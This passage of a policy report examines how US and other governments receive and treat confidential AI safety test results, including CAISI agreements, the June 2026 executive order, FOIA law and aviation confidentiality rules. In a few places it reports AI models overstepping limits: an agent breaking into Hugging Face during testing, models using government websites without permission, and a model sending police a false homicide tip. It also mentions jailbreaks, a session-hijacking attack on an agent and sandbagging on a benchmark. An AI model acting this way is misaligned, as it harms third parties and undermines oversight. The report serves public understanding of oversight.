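# How governments respond to safety test results that AI developers disclose in confidence

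## What developers disclose and what governments can do about it

By late March 2026, the American AI company Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. It could find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic thought the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). No federal statute required the warning or specified how officials should respond to it.

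Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test them before release, and some share what they learn with governments in confidence. A government can respond by restricting the model, having it withdrawn, punishing the company or taking no action. Its choice affects the public's exposure to danger and may influence whether other companies share bad results. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have faced a similar problem for decades, so their practice is a natural comparison.

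Anthropic made part of its finding public on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious vulnerabilities that a preview version of Mythos had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company said it did not plan a general release. It gave access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Later that month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff".

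### Capabilities, safeguards and incidents

The Mythos warning was based on a capability test, which measures what a model can do. A safeguard test measures how well the developer's protections stop the model from giving harmful help. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they flag as harmful. Testers typically look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past these protections.

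A dangerous capability calls for a different response than a weak safeguard. The capability stays in the model, so the practical question is who should have access to it. A developer can often repair a weak safeguard, so the question is whether to do that before or after release. In practice, decisions about access depend on the safeguards. Anthropic tied any general release of models as capable as Mythos to progress on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model.

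A chemistry test from late 2026 measures both the capabilities of AI models and their safeguards. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test put 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses to roughly 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. A score of 67% does not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, so an official who receives such a score still has to decide how much it means.

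The last kind of information is incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The evaluation prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Rules designed for products fit this kind of event poorly. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and only systems that a company offers to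 others. On a plain reading, a company might not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face breach.

### Who made the finding

An official also needs to know where a result comes from. Anthropic's briefing gave the government the company's own account of its own test results. Even if the company acted in good faith, this is a weakness, because it chose the tests, the timing and the emphasis.

The government can instead run its own tests, if the developer grants access. Senator Mark Warner has described an exercise in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, tried the Mythos preview on classified government systems. He said the model identified vulnerabilities in nearly all of them within hours, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing of Anthropic Mythos*. Officials added that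 the model had found the flaws rapidly but had not exploited them. Outsiders cannot check Warner's summary because the exercise was classified. Still, a briefing from Anthropic could not have supplied this kind of result, because the company could not have tested those systems by itself.

Developers still decide who gets this kind of access. Anthropic said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that, before the April announcement, it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to the model, though some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA therefore had no means of measuring the capability it had heard about. Outside assessors also depend on developers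 for access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Governments can also receive findings from companies other than the developer. Frontier models run on other firms' cloud services (Anthropic offered the Mythos preview through those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and business customers probe the models they buy. These companies may discover a fault in a model and report it to officials, with or without the developer's agreement. If the government reacts harshly, the developer suffers the consequences, not the firm that reported the fault, which may even be a competitor. Unlike a developer reporting on itself,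 such a firm has little reason to stay silent for fear of punishment, but officials have more reason to verify what it tells them.

### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

Disclosure is voluntary when a company gives a government safety information without a legal duty to do so, and mandatory when a law or binding order requires it. In the United States, after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the government set out to make AI developers report their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the start of that scheme in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty on the related matter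 of testing: providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm must evaluate them under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*).

In June 2026 the Trump administration returned to early government testing, this time on a voluntary basis. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order sets no consequence for a model that does badly. It also provides for a classified benchmark that covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves biological and chemical risks to other channels. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing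 metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Developers can refuse when governments ask for their cooperation instead of requiring it. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps, along with a narrow definition of the models covered and a review too short to find the risks. It adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models and test results.

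A developer that voluntarily discloses test results may have other interests at stake with the government. When Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, it was also in court with the same government, which had tried to declare it a supply chain risk after the company refused to change its contract with the Pentagon. A judge had blocked the designation while the case ran. A company may share test results out of conscience, to win goodwill, or because it expects rules and wants to shape them, and its motive is seldom clear from the results themselves.

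### Testing bodies and regulators

Most confidential AI test results go first to government testing bodies, which evaluate models but cannot block or withdraw them on their own. The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and has had agreements with developers for access to their models. It was long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

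Depending on the statute, a regulator can set binding standards, demand records, impose fines or order a product off the market. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts the US centre, CAISI, with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. Both sides have a point, because CAISI's findings neither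 bind anyone nor reach the public, which leaves its influence dependent on the officials who read them.

Under the June order, the NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" and therefore which ones the government asks to see. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch an error. The director has considerable influence over who enters the process but no power under the order to stop a release.

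### The possible responses

A government that learns of a dangerous capability, a broken safeguard or an incident has four broad options with respect to the company:

- It can set conditions, so that release goes ahead only for certain users, for certain purposes or after a certain date.
- It can bring about a withdrawal, by order or by persuasion, as when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.
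- It can take enforcement action, penalising the company for the fault itself or for reporting it late, incompletely or misleadingly.
- It can do nothing, either because officials judged the risk acceptable or because nobody with authority took the matter up.

These responses can overlap. A condition that a company cannot meet in practice has the same effect as a withdrawal, and a long review may look like inaction to outsiders. A government can also leave the company alone and use the information to protect itself. Much of the June order takes this approach. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the cyber defences of military, intelligence and civilian networks. If a model can find old flaws in critical software, repairing the software may do more good than restricting one developer, since other developers will probably reach the same capability.

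### Aviation and medical devices as a comparison

Most of the comparison is with three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation. It approves the design of an aircraft type before manufacturers can sell it for ordinary use, certifies airlines and pilots, and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying a type of aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the FAA. It investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and publishes recommendations, which the FAA must answer but need not follow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices according to risk. To sell most devices in the highest-risk class, such as implanted pacemakers, companies need FDA approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. Lower-risk devices face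 less strict requirements. The FDA can withdraw an approval or order a recall, though companies carry out most recalls without an order.

CAISI somewhat resembles the NTSB in that both make technical findings and neither can order anything out of service. But the NTSB can subpoena testimony and documents, and it publishes its conclusions, so the public can see when a regulator ignores them.

The larger difference is that an aircraft type or a pacemaker needs approval before sale, which its regulator can restrict, suspend or withdraw. Airlines must also notify the authorities of accidents, and device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Voluntary reports add to these compulsory ones, so an aviation regulator gives up relatively little by treating a volunteer leniently. US federal law requires no such approval for AI models, and a confidential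 briefing may be the government's only source of information. Officials risk losing that source if they respond harshly, and even if they are lenient, they have no compulsory reports to reveal what developers leave out.

Washington may still have power over a release, even though the June order states that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Those words limit only what the section creates. They do not stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Fable 5 suspension is evidence that companies cannot assume nobody will intervene just because the framework is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes a bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If this is right, AI developers already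 face something close to a licence, but without the published criteria that an aircraft manufacturer can read in advance.

Governments can also regulate products without approving them before sale. American car makers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior federal approval, but the road safety agency can still order a recall. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing authorities could deal with some of the harms that a reporting system uncovers, and that reviewing those authorities would show where new ones are needed. Comparisons with aircraft and devices therefore need to consider each regulatory power separately. Lessons about how to treat a candid reporter may carry over to AI, but lessons about when to ground a fleet apply only if someone has a comparable power over AI systems.

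Congress may still grant that authority. Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals in early December 2026, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three had become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers both the scope and the timing of any legislation uncertain.

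## How AI test results reach governments

For now, American officials learn about unreleased AI models mainly through tests that developers have agreed to let them run. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The institute gained access to each company's major new models before and after public release and planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

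The Trump administration kept the arrangement but shifted its emphasis. It renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The testers kept looking for much the same dangers: cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI the lead on national security assessments. Neither side has said publicly which terms changed.

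On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That figure seems to combine tests done before and after release, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials had a result early enough to affect a launch. Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part, but its count leaves out Meta.

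### What happens to a model under an agreement

A test begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Testing a version that answers freely shows what someone could get from the model after finding a jailbreak or stealing a copy. That version also looks more dangerous than the product customers will use, so an official reading the result needs to know which version CAISI tested.

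The agreements also allow tests on classified systems. Sometimes the test questions are secret, because a realistic test of weapons knowledge reveals what the government knows and what it worries about. If those questions passed through a developer's servers, the company's staff might be able to read them.

CAISI is too small to have experts on every weapon, so it convenes specialists from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The founding members in November 2024 came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NIST says evaluators from across government may join in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. People in several other agencies may therefore know about a finding as soon as CAISI does. NIST's announcement contains no rule about which of them may keep a copy or pass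 it on.

The developer also hears about problems, since one declared purpose of the agreements is to bring about voluntary product improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is about the easiest case for a confidential system because the flaws were specific, the company could fix them, and publicity before the fix would have helped attackers.

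An earlier result was harder to act on. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers got past its safeguards in most of the cases they tried. The institutes published this in November 2024, about a month after Anthropic released the model, and noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. A weakness so common across the industry had no quick fix, and neither institute could have stopped the model's release.

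Testing methods have also fallen behind the products. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. In the incidents described earlier, where agents broke into systems during tests, the steps they took mattered more than their final answers.

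Only a general description of these agreements is public. NIST has named the companies and confirmed that they give access to models before and after release, that they provide versions with fewer safeguards, that testing can be classified, and that other agencies are involved. Its announcement does not cover how many days CAISI gets, whether it receives a copy of the model or only remote access, whether a company may dispute a finding before other agencies see it, or what either side must do after a bad result. The last omission probably matters most to a developer deciding how much to show. The AI Action Plan instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, so a result that a company shared to improve its product could reach an agency with the power to penalise the company, and NIST's description does not rule this out.

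CAISI has a weak legal basis. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give it permanent standing, but Congress had passed none by May. The administration can therefore change the centre's work by instruction, as it did within weeks of the new agreements.

### The executive order of 2 June

The Mythos model led the administration to consider measures stricter than voluntary agreements. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review compulsory, and a draft that President Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days and made participation voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

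Under the framework described in Section 3 of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before any public release. If the framework had existed in April, officials would have had access to Mythos before the technology firms in Project Glasswing received it. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order does not require the government to finish its tests in that time or give the developer a verdict. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can withhold results. The order also does not specify what a developer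 must show officials to find out whether its model is covered.

The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the classified benchmark as one against which "industry may assess their models". This suggests that developers might run the test themselves, but the order does not mention self-testing, and only staff with security clearances could do it.

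The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI. The NSA director decides which models are covered and must consult several officials, but the order lists no one from Commerce among them. A developer with a CAISI agreement therefore faces a second government process for the same model, run by different agencies. Some administration officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

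Section 2(d) creates a separate channel, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for flaws in software. The Treasury had 30 days to set it up with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, all on a voluntary basis for the private side. The clearinghouse has four main jobs:

- to coordinate scanning, so that several organisations do not search the same software at once or get in each other's way
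- to find flaws and confirm that they are real
- to decide which repairs are most urgent
- to coordinate the distribution of patches

Mythos produced the kind of finding that needs this treatment. When a model finds thousands of flaws in other companies' products, their maintainers need to hear about them in a sensible order and before attackers do. But the clearinghouse covers software that an AI model can break, and on an ordinary reading its remit doesn't include jailbreaks of the model itself. A developer that finds a way around its own safeguards would still have to report it to CAISI, the NSA or the White House.

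The order gives nobody the power to stop a release and sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part or ignores advice. However, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials. The government also has leverage because it helps choose which partners get early access. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this leverage against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a reasonable worry, though it concerns early access and not whether a company may release a model.

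The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the government power to stop a model's release. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30, and developers could generally release it only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the June order's benchmark leaves out.

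### A framework that only some companies have seen

Agencies had until 1 August to turn the order's outline into a working framework. The White House confirmed on 3 August that the document was final and met with industry partners the next day, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The administration chose not to publish the framework, and CBS News found on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

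The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had written to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

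There are fair reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which capabilities worried American officials. These reasons apply less clearly to the rest of the framework. The order called for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risks, and left their content to the agencies. If those terms are secret, smaller developers cannot weigh them in advance, and outsiders cannot check whether the government follows them.

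### Who sees the findings

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing them while agencies put the new order into effect. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It kept testing models and working with other agencies. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, while White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks worried that any overzealous testing process would slow releases, whoever ran it.

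The instruction was supposed to cover a period of transition, but the reports did not resume when that period ended. The White House completed the framework in August, the same month Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, and there were still no new reports by November. The chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the centre is only a partial exception, because the company published it.

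In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Around the time of Burns's departure, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. By then the centre had its present name, CAISSI, which reflects President Trump's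 decision in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

The November account of staff reporting informally to a White House office is consistent with that plan, but it does not prove that the three officials had moved. CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but a developer that signed an agreement with a civilian standards agency can expect the president's staff to have access to its results, and perhaps to hear them first.

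The White House also has a body that hears from developers directly, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The others in charge are a senior Pentagon official, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Ferguson's role matters to a company deciding what to disclose, because the FTC can take companies to court for deceiving consumers.

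The force's first known case came within a week, when Anthropic told it about incidents, discovered in late September, in which Anthropic's models had used government and other systems without permission. One model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had broken into its systems. Separately, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

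The force responded by demanding that every AI company "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and said this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, treated the statement as the end of an approach that had been voluntary at least in name. They also noted that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that stayed silent.

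The statement cites no statute either. It calls reporting a national security obligation and refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Reporting an incident to the task force is therefore still legally voluntary, although few developers would want to refuse. The demand also covers only incidents, so it does not apply when a company measures a dangerous capability in its own laboratory, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

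Private auditors may soon produce their own findings. On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI accord in September, and the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by the January date to review compliance. None of these milestones involves sending the auditor's findings to the government. They also don't answer an earlier question from Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, who asked what government testing was for if companies were to rely on their own evaluators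 and outside firms.

### The British institute

UK AISI also depends on agreements with developers and has no statutory right to test a model, but it can still get deep access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let the institute examine safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers used versions of the models that would not refuse requests and prototypes of safeguards that the company had not made public. They could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations for danger. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, many of which led to fixes.

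Testing by two governments helps because one team may find what the other missed, and UK AISI has by far the larger budget. How much it helps depends on who tests first. The June order provides for American access before a developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners", a term it does not define. If American officials count a foreign institute as one of those partners, they go first, and the British testers may have only the days left before launch. The developer could still give both governments access on the same day, because the order binds American agencies and not the company. But a firm that wants the American government's goodwill may hesitate to do so, and any weakness that only the British team could have found would then be discovered later.

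### Where disclosure is mandatory

Some laws require developers to report safety information to an authority. None of those in the table below makes a company submit every new model for government testing before release, although the EU can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Most of the duties concern incidents, which the laws define fairly narrowly. Under California's SB 53, for example, a poor score on a safeguard test is not by itself a "critical safety incident".

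The same law requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the closest American counterpart to what Anthropic volunteered about Mythos. The state laws may not last in their present form, because the law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state laws on AI.

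The table includes the EU's code of practice, although signing it is voluntary, because the code gives developers a recognised way to meet the AI Act's binding duties.

| Law or code | Status | What the developer gives the authority | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
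| | | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (largest developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks |
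| | | Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, optional | A safety framework, and a report on each model's risks and safeguards | Model report generally by the time of release |
| | | First reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

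## What confidentiality protects and what it leaves open

A company that gives officials a test result in confidence may be relying on them not to publish it, not to pass it to other agencies, or not to use it against the company. The word "confidential" can suggest all three promises, but an agency can make one without the others. For example, an agency that promises only not to publish a result can still send it to a prosecutor or use it to fine the company.

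NIST has not published the terms that would show which promises AI developers receive. The general law on government records partly makes up for this, but it covers only publication.

### Commercial secrets under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemption most likely to apply to an AI test result is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential", so the courts had to decide what it means.

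In 1974 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that information was confidential if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

This test proved hard to apply to safety information that companies had volunteered. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The nuclear industry had founded INPO after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and every American plant operator belonged to it. The reports drew on candid comments from plant workers. INPO gave the reports to the NRC on the understanding that nobody else would see them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused to release them, arguing that publication would impair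 its ability to get necessary information from INPO.

The courts then spent years considering whether publication would make the reports worse. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that a trial court twice sided with the NRC and an appeals panel twice sent the case back for more evidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit held, by seven votes to four, that volunteered information is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. It kept the harm test only for information that companies had to supply. The court treated INPO's reports as voluntary even though the NRC had the power to compel such information. By the same reasoning, a developer's test result would still count as voluntary even if the government could have demanded it under some other law.

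In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court got rid of the competitive-harm test. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food-stamp payments every year. A trial court found that releasing the figures could do the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the release. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the statute does not require substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

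The D.C. Circuit's test for volunteered information, whether the provider customarily keeps it private, now applies to compulsory information too. The Supreme Court saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" two meanings. It did not decide whether the provider always needs an assurance of privacy from the government, because the shops had one. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions. An assurance can be explicit, such as a notice on an agency's website, or implied by how the agency has treated similar records. Information is no longer confidential if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish it. Under a separate requirement that Congress added in 2016, which applies to newer requests, an agency withholding information must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest that the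 exemption protects.

A developer's private test result would probably qualify for the exemption, but a requester could argue that the industry does not customarily keep such results private, since developers publish many safety results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The argument would be weaker for a result on an unreleased model or for the exact wording of a jailbreak. The exemption also covers only information "obtained from a person", and a federal agency does not count as a person. If CAISI measures a failure rate itself, the figure is at least partly the government's own work, and CAISI might need a different exemption, such as the one for classified records.

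When FOIA's Exemption 4 applies, it allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. But FOIA does not restrict how agencies use information or share it with each other, and it does not authorize them to withhold information from Congress.

### What aviation law promises

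For aviation, Congress went further than Exemption 4. In 1996 it passed the law now found in the U.S. Code under *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, 49 U.S.C. 40123. The FAA must withhold volunteered safety or security information if its administrator makes two findings:

- Disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information, which helps the FAA to carry out its safety and security responsibilities.
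- Withholding the information is consistent with those responsibilities.

The law was a response to how some airlines handled flight-recorder data. They analysed it for trends that could reveal a problem before it caused an accident. They let FAA staff look at the data but not take it away, because the public might then obtain it through FOIA. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the regulation that carries out the statute, interprets "inhibit" to mean "discourage", so the agency does not have to show that reports would stop altogether.

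The FAA protects a type of information by designating it in a written order. It normally publishes a proposed order and invites comments before it decides. When it needs information urgently, it can skip that step at the provider's request, which can be oral, but the protection then usually lasts no more than 60 days. If the FAA later withdraws an order, it must still protect whatever it received while the order was in force. A company can therefore know how the FAA will treat its information before handing it over. AI developers have no public equivalent, and even a private assurance from CAISI would come from an office whose work the White House has redirected by instruction.

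The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, still let the FAA disclose protected information in four situations:

- to explain a new rule or policy, but only in summary and without names
- to correct a danger that continues uncorrected
- to carry out a criminal investigation or prosecution
- to comply with a law on threats to civil aviation

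An order can add grounds for disclosure for a particular programme. A court can also require disclosure, for instance when a passenger sues an airline. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA first contacts the company that submitted it, and releases it voluntarily only if both agree.

Confidentiality does not stop the FAA from acting on what it learns. It can open an inspection, change its rules or issue an airworthiness directive. It can also show an airline's report to a manufacturer if it needs the manufacturer's help to assess a dangerous part, but the manufacturer may share the report only with people who need it to fix the problem.

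The FAA's rules define "disclose" as releasing information to someone other than a federal agency, so sending a report to the FBI does not count as disclosure. Before receiving a report, the other agency must promise in writing that it has a safety or security need for it, will protect it from publication and will limit access to staff who need it. The FAA gives a criminal investigation into possible safety violations as an example of such a need. One commenter suggested that the FAA contact the company before each transfer, but the FAA would not commit to this.

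The rules protect information from disclosure, but other policies determine whether it can be used against its provider. A company can therefore face enforcement action over a report that is fully protected from disclosure. The FAA acknowledged that airlines and individuals were unlikely to take part without some penalty protection, which in aviation is a promise not to punish a reporter for what the report reveals. But it chose to set the limits of that protection programme by programme.

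Two limits on this law's protection would matter if Congress copied it for AI. The law protects only what arrives through the designated programme, so if air traffic control reports the same incident separately, the FAA can release that report. Similarly, if a cloud company reported a developer's broken safeguard outside the programme, its report would be unprotected. The rules also exclude information that a company must provide under a contract or as a condition of doing business with the government. Several AI developers sell to federal agencies, and the White House has told all of them that reporting incidents is "not optional". Under a definition like the FAA's, they might struggle to show that their reports were voluntary.

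### Medical devices, the European Union and California

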